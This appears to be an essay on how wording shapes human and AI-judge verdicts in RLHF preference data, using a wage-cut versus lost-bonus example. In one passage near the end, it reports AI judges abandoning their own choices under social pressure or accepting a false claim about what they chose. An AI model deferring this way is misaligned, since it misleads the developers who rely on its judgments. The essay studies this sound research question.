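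Deliberate experiments can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. If the system makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with confirmation bias, who discounts unwelcome evidence, tends to stay with it. Biechy and colleagues show that this test identifies confirmation bias but can fail when the misperception is fixed. The frame term is more like a fixed misperception because it adds the same amount each time. Another experiment, showing people both descriptions, reveals the size of the gap but leaves the neutral point unknown.

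### Values and errors in the same behavior

So far, the calculation has treated the frame term as something to remove. But if people take "bonus" to mean that the employer never promised the money, the 1.83 reflects their values, and removing it would be a mistake. The verdicts are again the same on either reading, so they can't show which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a "planner" p, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer knows only the behavior, π, and any pair that satisfies p(R) = π explains it perfectly.

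Their first theorem is that every possible reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. The observer in this theorem already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person would teach the observer nothing more.

Scientists often deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Since running p on R yields the behavior, no explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than that minimum:

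- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values behaving in exactly this way, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person values the opposite, and always chooses the worst action.

A sensible explanation of someone's behavior is probably longer than an absurd one, because it has to specify which biases people have and how strong each one is. A preference for simplicity would then favor the absurd explanations. It also can't distinguish sensible values from their exact opposites, because reversing both the values and the planner gives the same behavior and adds almost no length. These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

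The theorem relies heavily on implausible planners, such as one in which annotators always mean the opposite of what they say. A developer can safely rule those out, but several reasonable explanations of the bonus pair remain. People may care only about the money and be misled by "wage cut", or care only about the money and be misled by "bonus". They may also care about broken promises and make no error. All three explanations predict the 61 percent and 20 percent results.

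### What assumptions about error can do

Armstrong and Mindermann think people's values may still be learnable if a developer can supply good normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about values and rationality that do not come from observation alone. People must already share such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree.

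According to earlier research described in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's errors can even be useful if we have a correct account of them. To see how this might work, suppose a developer somehow knew that "lost bonus" is neutral and that "wage cut" adds 1.83. Someone who objects under both descriptions must find the act clearly unfair, while someone who objects only to the "wage cut" finds it closer to borderline. A perfectly consistent judge would give the same answer under both descriptions, which would reveal less about how unfair they find the act.

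The most encouraging practical result comes from Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They add a reliability factor b to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

An AI judge estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each choice, and b falls from near 1 towards 0 as that estimate rises. When b is close to 0, the formula gives a probability of about one half whatever the scores are, so the choice has almost no effect on the reward model's training.

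They tested the method on a large set of questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, with simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained in the ordinary way on these choices answered correctly about 1.7 percent of the time. With the adjustment, it answered correctly 67.6 percent of the time, up from 42.4 percent before training.

The improvement depended heavily on how well the AI judge recognized each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four kinds where it was right less than 55 percent of the time, accuracy rose by one point at most. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to tune the method and to correct the judge where it tended to get a bias backwards.

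There is no such answer key for the bonus pair. Suppose the model receives only the outcome, with equal numbers of verdicts from the two descriptions, and the AI judge dismisses every objection to the wage cut as biased. Only 14 percent of the remaining verdicts are then "unfair" (20 out of 139). If the judge instead dismisses everyone who accepted the loss of the bonus, 67.5 percent are "unfair" (81 out of 120). The result depends on which verdicts the judge dismisses, and the first share is lower than under either description, while the second is higher.

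Horter and colleagues recognize that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They respond that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defense is convincing for errors in probability, where mathematics gives the right answer. It is less convincing for fairness, because the experiments show that people's verdicts change but don't show which verdict is wrong.

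*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels, which it treats as accurate, to correct a large set from AI judges. This can remove errors the AI judges add, but not a framing effect in the human labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that changed the question so that annotators' answers would better fit the assumed model. In some of them, the learned reward improved.

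Developers can also change what they assume a verdict measures. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an action by how far it falls short of the best alternative they can imagine. They got better results on mathematical reasoning and human preference data when they trained on that assumption. If people judge this way, "unfair" might mean that the company had a better option, and the wording could affect which options come to mind. The same labels would then support a different conclusion about what people value.

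For the bonus pair, an adequate assumption must specify whether the two descriptions fit one outcome and, if so, where the neutral point lies. The information view implies two outcomes, so under it we keep both figures, 61 and 20 percent. The reference-point view gives a reason to treat "wage cut" as neutral and use 61 percent. The error view requires a single figure but gives no way to choose it.

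## Do annotators and AI judges show the same sensitivity?

The percentages in these calculations come from Canadians who answered a telephone survey in the 1980s. Annotators today read text on a screen, usually for pay and with written instructions, and language models give many of the verdicts. Either could react to the difference between "wage cut" and "lost bonus" much more strongly than the Canadians did, or hardly at all.

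The available evidence is indirect. Researchers have asked annotators to rate chatbot replies, dangerous requests and offensive tweets, and have asked language models about snow shovels, salaries and medical risks. None of these experiments used the three pairs from 1986.

Many studies of annotators and AI judges measure inconsistency rather than framing effects. Inconsistent ratings can cancel out in a large dataset, while a framing effect moves the average in one direction.

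### Inconsistent ratings in two feedback datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an ordinary greeting three times, and gave the replies scores of 10, 50 and 100.

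The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They attributed 25, mostly about greetings and plain facts, to people having no real opinion, and 14 to constructed preferences. We can't infer from these shares how common such answers are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. Only four of the 44 involved ethical or political values, so they are also weak evidence about fairness.

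Repeating an item with the same wording can't reveal a framing effect. Someone who reads about the same wage cut twice may call it unfair both times and appear consistent, even if describing it as the loss of a bonus would have changed their answer.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, is more useful here. In it, 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent:

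| Topic of the two requests | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, more than a fifth of annotators rated the two wordings very differently, but their differences canceled out, so the averages were almost the same. Only the reactor pair seems to show a framing effect, with an average shift of about 15 points.

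Even that shift may have a good explanation. One request was for a way to increase the reactor's activity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other was for a way to maximize its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second could sound more like a misguided attempt at efficiency than sabotage. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the annotators may have disagreed.

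Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated both versions of two requests. The average shift was 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs (p = 0.025). About 13 percent of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. If the other 13 moved by less than that, those two must have moved by at least 35 points on average to produce the reported shift. A result that depends this much on two people is weak evidence, and the researchers say they did not design the survey as a controlled experiment.

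Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms requests. In the simulation behind this part of the paper, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 requests changed their label when all five came from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. Drawing from any smaller group would probably have changed some labels, and a comparison with a randomly chosen half would have shown how many.

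The more consistent half also rated requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. This gap is wrongly described in the paper's abstract as the shift that filtering produces. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

It is also unclear whether the stricter annotators were more consistent. The researchers compared how much a person's ratings varied among requests on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied among randomly chosen requests. But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who scores nearly every harmful request close to 100 will show little variation within a theme, so the measure may partly reflect strictness rather than consistency.

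Still, the result matters for developers who plan to drop unreliable annotators. Age, education, politics and the other traits in the data hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen people in advance. And if inconsistency goes with leniency, removing inconsistent annotators also makes the trained system stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

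### Choices that annotators did not recognize as switched

Wu tested how firmly annotators hold on to a choice they have just made. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI reply in 20 pairs. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

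Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 switches (91 percent). One participant had picked a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply instead, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Psychologists call this choice blindness, and they had already found it with photographs of faces and moral opinions. But the written reasons suggest that fewer people were completely fooled than the 91 percent implies. In 42 cases, the reason clearly described the substituted reply. In 69 cases, it described something from the reply the person had chosen, so they still remembered part of their choice. The other 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people may have noticed that something was wrong and not bothered to say so.

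Failing to notice a switch is different from showing a framing effect. In the surveys by Kahneman and colleagues, the description came before the verdict and changed it. In Wu's experiment, people had already judged both replies, and the switch changed only what the page showed as their choice. Someone could have a stable preference for clear explanations and still trust the page when it shows the wrong one, and someone could remember every choice perfectly and still judge a lost bonus more leniently than a wage cut. The experiment suggests that many annotators are not strongly attached to their choices, which would make them easier to influence, but it doesn't show that different wording would have changed what they chose.

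Ordinary annotation tools also do not switch people's answers. In Wu's experiment on reward models, halving the reward signal barely affected accuracy. For that experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a public set of about 160,000 human comparisons and did not use the 50 participants' labels.

Wu trained two sizes of reward model on the altered data and measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. The gap halved in the smaller model when about 16 percent of the labels were reversed, and in the larger model when about 33 percent were reversed. Accuracy on unaltered test data fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 percent reversed.

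A little arithmetic explains why accuracy holds up. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer reply A, and a random share s of all labels is then reversed. The share of labels that favor A becomes

0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2s)

A framing effect can reverse a majority judgment that random errors would only weaken. In the wage-cut survey, 61 percent of people called the act unfair. Reversing a quarter of the verdicts at random would lower that to 55.5 percent, halving the majority's lead over an even split. "Unfair" would remain the more popular answer as long as fewer than half the verdicts were reversed, so a test that checks only which answer is more popular would detect almost none of this change. Describing the cut as a lost bonus lowers the figure to 20 percent, which reverses the majority.

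A weaker signal still causes practical problems. For each of 200 prompts, Wu had a language model write 64 replies and used the reward models to pick the best. The reward model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, as judged by the model trained on the original labels. But the scores the half-reversed model gave its chosen replies kept rising as it had more to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

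Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of comparisons with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is a concern for fairness questions that divide opinion almost evenly, since their score gaps are likely to be small.

### The layout of the task and the question asked

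Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether similar effects occur when people label training data, and whether they carry over to the trained model.

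Researchers recruited 917 American annotators to mark tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. All annotators had the same definitions, and all 3,000 tweets appeared in each of five layouts. Because the researchers assigned annotators to layouts at random, the layout is the most likely cause of any clear difference in labels between layouts.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
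|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators found the fewest tweets of both kinds when they answered on one screen, the layout that takes the fewest clicks. The largest differences between layouts were about seven points, far below the 29 to 41 points between the descriptions in the 1986 pairs. But the tweets were the same in every layout, so the annotators were reacting only to how the task was arranged.

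Kern and colleagues trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. When predicting offensive language, the four models trained on multi-screen labels agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model trained on one-screen labels agreed with them less, at 0.68 to 0.75. The layout therefore affected the models' predictions, but models were no better at predicting labels from their own layout than labels from the others. The hate speech models also showed no such division between one-screen and multi-screen labels.

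This is stronger evidence about annotation than the small framing survey, because it uses many more people and follows the effect through to a trained model. However, it concerns how questions are arranged, not how an act is described. A tired annotator who clicks quickly through two screens is making a different kind of mistake from someone who thinks people are less entitled to a bonus than to a wage, and the second person may not be mistaken at all.

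*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* examined trained reward models instead of annotators. It had ten public models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and then did the same for the worst thing ever. Nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones when scoring answers to the "best" question. The average pattern reversed for the "worst" question, although only five models showed the reversal individually.

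The reward models did not treat "worst" as the exact opposite of "best", and some words, including "depends", scored well on both. The researchers compare this to people choosing between two holidays. People look mainly at the attractions when they have to pick one and mainly at the drawbacks when they have to cancel one, so they can pick and cancel the same exciting but expensive trip.

The two questions have different right answers, so unequal scores are not strictly a framing effect. But they give a reason to doubt that a developer could ask annotators which reply is less fair and then reverse the answers.

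### How language models judge prices and pay

AI judges learn from text that people wrote, and often from human ratings, so they could inherit people's reactions to wording. Their training data may also include reports of the original experiments. A model that gives the same answer as the Canadians could be applying a similar sense of fairness or repeating a famous result.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, put the snow shovel question to GPT-4. They told the model to answer as a person with one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination, or 2,400 in all. The model always called the original increase to $20 unfair or very unfair when it played a left-wing person, but was more accepting when it played a conservative or a libertarian.

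Larger increases seemed only slightly less fair. On the four-point scale, each extra dollar lowered the average rating by between 0.004 and 0.009 points. At that rate, an increase of $85 would score 0.3 to 0.8 points below an increase of $1. The Canadians who heard about a grocery chain's different markups had also paid little attention to the amount.

To check for memorization, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages. They also had GPT-4 write ten new versions, such as one about a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, and ten more designed to produce different answers. Each check added 2,400 answers, and the political pattern survived in most respects. But in the translated versions, the "liberal" answers were more tolerant of price increases than the "moderate" ones, perhaps because "liberal" means something different outside English-speaking countries.

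These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 was only repeating a memorized answer about snow shovels. They can't rule out that it had learned stereotypes about what socialists and libertarians think, which would apply just as well to bread. As in 1986, each story described the price increase in only one way. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can produce plausible fairness verdicts, but not whether describing the same increase differently would change them.

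In another experiment, *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave Shafir, Diamond and Tversky's survey questions about inflation to six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question ten times, giving 60 answers per question.

The models were much better than people at adjusting for inflation when the question had a correct answer. They correctly ranked a 2 percent raise with no inflation above a 5 percent raise with 4 percent inflation in 98 percent of answers, compared with 71 percent of people in the original study. Their rankings of the three house sales were correct just as often as their rankings of the raises. On this evidence, a current AI judge is unlikely to accept a raise below inflation because of an arithmetic error.

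They were less consistent about a choice between two contracts, the study's closest thing to a true framing test. A company is selling computers for delivery in two years, and prices will probably rise by about 20 percent by then. It can fix the price now at $1,200 or charge the market price at delivery.

One version describes the contracts in terms of real profit and mentions that a fixed price leaves the company exposed to inflation. All 60 answers to this version chose the future market price. The other version describes the fixed price of $1,200 as certain and the market price as uncertain, and 60 percent of answers chose the market price. This 40-point gap is wider than the 22-point gap among people, who chose the market price 81 and 59 percent of the time, respectively.

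This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of wording alone, because the first version also includes some of the reasoning that readers would otherwise have to do themselves. The sixty answers also came from only six models, so they aren't independent opinions. But the comparison does show that a model can be good at inflation arithmetic and still be influenced by how a choice is described.

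The question closest to fairness concerned two publishing firms. The first gave half its editors a 6 percent raise and the rest 1 percent, in a year without inflation. The second gave 15 and 10 percent when inflation was 9 percent, so its raises were worth about 5.5 and 0.9 percent after inflation, nearly the same as the first firm's. Yet 60 percent of the models' answers predicted worse morale at the first firm, where the raises before inflation were smaller, compared with 49 percent of people's answers.

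That prediction may be correct, since real employees react to face values. But a model could accurately predict people's money illusion without sharing it, so the answers don't show what the model itself would call fair. Some answers also named the original study, and an AI judge that recognizes a textbook problem may behave differently when a user describes a real pay dispute.

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked several leading models to divide resources fairly, and found that the models tended to raise the total benefit instead of sharing it equally. The models' idea of a fair division was "somewhat sensitive" to how the researchers represented people's preferences and less sensitive to the real-world setting. The best way to make a model follow a particular standard of fairness was to state the standard as a mathematical objective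 and leave out the word "fairness", which seemed to bring in the model's own ideas. The verdicts of AI judges, like those of human annotators, may therefore depend on the wording of the instruction as well as the wording of the case.

### How language models respond to equivalent descriptions

Other experiments isolate the effect of the description better but don't test fairness. Horton and colleagues used five language models to repeat a 1988 study in which people divided a safety budget between cars and highways. The models chose among the same four divisions while the researchers varied which one was labeled the current budget. All five models favored whichever option had that label. The label multiplied the odds of choosing an option over another by about 2.5 for GPT-4 (e^0.931) and about 1.4 for GPT-4o (e^0.316). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek fell in between.

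This resembles the way people use a past price or wage as a reference. It also raises the same difficulty as the car dealer's discount, because the current budget is a fact about the world, and someone who worries about the disruption of changing it could reasonably give it weight.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by describing the same probability in two ways. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, in which someone has to decide whether to take a risk. One version might give a 60 percent chance of success, and the other a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. Two people checked that each pair of versions described the same decision. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

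The seven models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across them, the recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of cases. The rate was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 63 percent, and lowest for Qwen3-VL-235B, at 22 percent. It was 33 percent for GPT-5 and 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so more capable models still showed the effect. None of the seven belongs to the generation released in fall 2026.

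Answers went straight from yes to no in only 0.63 percent of cases, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". In the most common pattern, a model was uncertain when it read about the chance of success and advised against the action when it read about the chance of failure. Most preference data comes from forced choices between two replies, where an uncertain judge still has to pick one. Shifts into or out of "uncertain" could therefore produce more reversed labels than the 0.63 percent suggests, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

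Random variation can't explain the changes. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational wording, answers to the same version differed 7.1 percent of the time, while answers to different versions differed 34.3 percent of the time. Unlike the respondents in 1986, each model read both versions, in separate sessions, so changes in its answers can be observed directly.

When the researchers stated both probabilities in every prompt, the rate of change fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level of ordinary variation. Telling the models to look past the wording helped less, lowering the rate to 22.8 percent. Stating both numbers works because they add up to 100 percent. There is no equally neutral way to write out a wage cut and a lost bonus, because people disagree about whether the two descriptions carry the same information.

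On moral questions, language models can also show a wording bias that people don't. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that language models preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas more strongly than human participants did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question to make "no" mean the opposite course of action could flip their advice. The human participants didn't show this bias. Comparisons of models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely source. If so, AI judges' reactions to wording don't come only from human biases, and developers can't estimate them by surveying people.

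AI judges may also defer to an opinion presented with the case. Wu ran a version of the switched-choice experiment on fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Command-A and two or three models each from the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After a model had chosen a reply and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time.

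Some models seemed to rely on rereading their own explanations. Four became much easier to mislead when their first answer had been only a letter, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Social pressure worked far better than misinformation. When the researcher described the choice correctly but added that the other reply was much better, the median model changed its answer 91 percent of the time.

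In automated labeling, usually nobody argues with the AI judge, but the description of a case can still imply an opinion. A worker who writes that the company "cut our wages" has already hinted that it acted unfairly. A judge so easily swayed by a stated opinion might also be swayed by a hint. Wu did not test descriptions of this kind, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

The largest gap in any of these experiments comes from a voting problem in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to imagine that all living people must choose A or B. Everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough others choose it. One wording begins by saying that anyone who chooses A will survive. The other says that everyone will survive if more than half choose B, and the reader must infer that choosing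 A is always safe. The outcomes are the same except in an exact tie, which the second wording does not cover. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second.

The second wording may suggest that the writer hopes people will choose B, so the models could be responding to a hint about what others will do. That would be sensible in a problem where the best choice depends on everyone else. The effect varied widely between model families. DeepSeek models chose B 25 percent of the time with the first wording and 35 percent with the second, while the three Mistral models never chose B in 60 trials with the first and always chose it in 60 trials with the second. In the 1986 surveys, changing the description shifted the proportions, but the public remained divided. A developer who used one of those Mistral models to judge this problem would get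 unanimous labels with either wording, and so would see no disagreement to suggest that the wording had decided them.

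## What happens when many people's verdicts are combined?

Developers often collect several verdicts on the same item and take a majority vote. This works well if people make different mistakes, because when one annotator misreads a reply and another is tired, the rest usually outvote them. But a description that everyone reads can influence them all in the same direction, and then a vote makes the problem worse.

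### A vote of 101 annotators

Suppose 101 annotators work separately and answer the pay question as the Canadians did in 1986. Each has a 61 percent chance of saying "unfair" after reading about a wage cut and a 20 percent chance after reading about a lost bonus. If p is that chance, the probability that at least 51 of them say "unfair" is

P(majority "unfair") = sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

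where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. The same formula works for smaller groups.

| Annotators | Majority "unfair" after "wage cut" | Majority "unfair" after "lost bonus" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 20% |
| 11 | 78% | 1% |
| 101 | 99% | Less than one in a billion |

The gap between the two descriptions grows from 41 points to almost 100. A developer who repeated the vote with 101 new people and the same wording would almost certainly get the same majority, and might take this as a sign that the verdict was reliable.

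People who trust the judgment of large groups often rely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, that chance approaches zero.

Suppose "acceptable" is the right verdict and a coin toss decides the wording. An annotator is then right 39 percent of the time after "wage cut" and 80 percent after "lost bonus", or 59.5 percent on average. According to the theorem, a majority of 101 independent annotators like this would be right about 97 percent of the time. But if all 101 read the same wording, the majority is almost always right after "lost bonus" and almost always wrong after "wage cut", so it is right only about 51 percent of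 the time, less often than a single annotator.

The annotators never talk to each other, but their verdicts are not independent in the sense the theorem requires. If one of them objects, the group has probably read "wage cut", so the chance that the next one objects rises from 40.5 to about 51 percent. A standard formula from survey statistics for correlated answers implies that the 101 annotators estimate the average share of objections about as precisely as five independent ones would, and that the estimate would never be more precise than that of six independent annotators, however many were added to the group.

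The developer could toss the coin separately for each annotator, which would make the verdicts independent again. The majority would then say "acceptable" about 97 percent of the time, so it would be wrong that often if the right verdict is "unfair". A different mixture of wordings could reverse the majority, as it did for the reward model that received only the outcome. Independence helps only if annotators tend to be right, and the developer can't tell from the verdicts whether they are.

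### Different baselines, same words

Annotators who read the same words can also compare the outcome with different reference points. This apparently happened when 42 percent of respondents objected to the car dealer ending its discount.

Suppose everyone agrees that a dealer should not use a shortage to charge more than the normal price, but 42 percent think the discounted price is normal and 58 percent think the list price is. If a dealer drops the discount during a shortage and charges the list price, people's verdicts will split 42 to 58. The verdicts would split the same way if everyone thought the discounted price was normal but 58 percent believed that dealers may charge whatever buyers will pay. People could settle the first dispute, but not the second, by agreeing on which price is normal.

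The real respondents probably disagreed about both the reference price and the rule for judging fairness. When the dealer added a surcharge to the list price, there was only one obvious reference price, yet 29 percent found the surcharge acceptable, so people did not all share one rule. But 71 percent objected to the surcharge and only 42 percent to the lost discount. Unless the difference in the final price explains this, at least 29 people in every 100 would side with the customer in the surcharge story and with the dealer in the discount story. A system that sorted annotators into "pro-customer" and "pro-dealer" groups would group these people by which story they had read.

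Asking for reasons can expose some of these differences. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowd workers judged the fairness of short texts, marked the words that influenced them and explained how their own background affected their reading. They drew on different parts of their lives for different texts, so a fixed record of age, gender and ethnicity would have missed much of that influence. However, the task took 32 minutes on average, and reflecting led some people to change their verdicts. The questions were also about social identity, so a developer interested in prices would have to ask what people considered normal.

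### The Borda count

A reward model has to combine all these verdicts into one score per reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks replies by Borda count, their average chance of beating the others. Their result covers verdicts that depend on hidden context, meaning information that affects the verdicts but that the model isn't given. Hidden context includes who the annotators are and what mistakes they make, so it also includes unrecorded wording and unstated baselines.

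The proof follows from how training adjusts the scores. Raising a reply's score improves the fit as long as the model underestimates how often that reply wins. With unlimited data and a separate score for every reply, training therefore stops when, for each reply a,

average over c of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = average over c of P(a preferred to c)

where c stands for the replies that a competes with. The right side is a's Borda count. The left side increases with r(a), so replies with higher Borda counts get higher scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

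One consequence is that a reply's rank depends on which other replies it competes with. Suppose annotators compare a reply that calls the end of the discount unfair with one that calls it acceptable, and choose the one that matches their own verdict. "Acceptable" wins 58 percent of the time and gets the higher score. Now add a clumsy version of the "unfair" reply. If 90 percent of annotators prefer the clear version to the clumsy one, and both lose to "acceptable" as before, the Borda counts are:

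| Reply | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| "Unfair", clearly written | (42 + 90) / 2 = 66% |
| "Acceptable" | (58 + 58) / 2 = 58% |
| "Unfair", clumsily written | (42 + 10) / 2 = 26% |

The clear "unfair" reply now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about the dealer. (If annotators had no preference between the two versions, each would reach only 46 percent and "acceptable" would stay ahead.)

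Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues consider sensitivity to near-copies a natural weakness to test for. They describe a repair that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. To use it, the developer must define how similar two replies are. For pay announcements, the developer would have to decide whether "wage cut" and "end of the bonus" are near-copies, which is the question people disagree about.

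A Borda count also tends to favor replies that most people can accept over replies that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. On the discount question, the count might favor a reply such as "it depends on which price you consider normal". If people mainly disagree about the baseline, that reply is the most accurate answer, even though it sounds evasive.

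### What researchers have found since

Before training, many developers take a majority vote on each comparison and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. For the bonus pair, 61 percent becomes a win for "unfair" and 20 percent becomes a loss, so the training data no longer shows how much people disagreed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a related 2025 finding that training follows the majority if only one person labels each comparison.

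Real reward models also can't score each reply independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can then rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the requirements that a model respect unanimous preferences and agree with majorities. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry penalty can enforce both.

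Other methods don't use a single score. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a system whose replies people would prefer to any rival system's at least half the time. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it varies which of the three replies it gives instead of always choosing the same one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under a standard model of how people choose, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a noticeably smaller worst-case loss of overall benefit than Nash learning does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes a system that represents groups of annotators in proportion to their size.

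All of these methods start from the recorded preferences. If every annotator read "wage cut", a method could follow every majority and every unanimous preference and still return a verdict that a different wording would have reversed.

### Three roles for annotators

Whose description the annotators should read depends on why they are being asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or hold authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne says little about framing effects, but each role suggests a different source for the description.

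If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment, they should read the description the designers would use. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators. A framing effect is then an error if the designers would have judged the two cases alike. The designers can overrule the annotators and write an instruction that says how to treat a withdrawn bonus. But they may not know that their own view also depends on the wording they had in mind.

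If annotators are reporting on some fact about fairness that holds whatever anyone thinks, they should get the most complete and accurate description available. Condorcet's reasoning and the warning about independence then both apply. Varying the description between annotators would at least show the developer that the evidence conflicts.

Annotators can also be evidence about what their community believes, which is how Kahneman and colleagues used their respondents. For that purpose, the right description is the one people would meet in ordinary life. If companies announce "the end of the bonus" and 20 percent of the public objects, 20 percent is the figure to record. Coyne recommends keeping percentages here instead of reducing them to a majority verdict, because the spread of opinion is part of what the developer wants to know.

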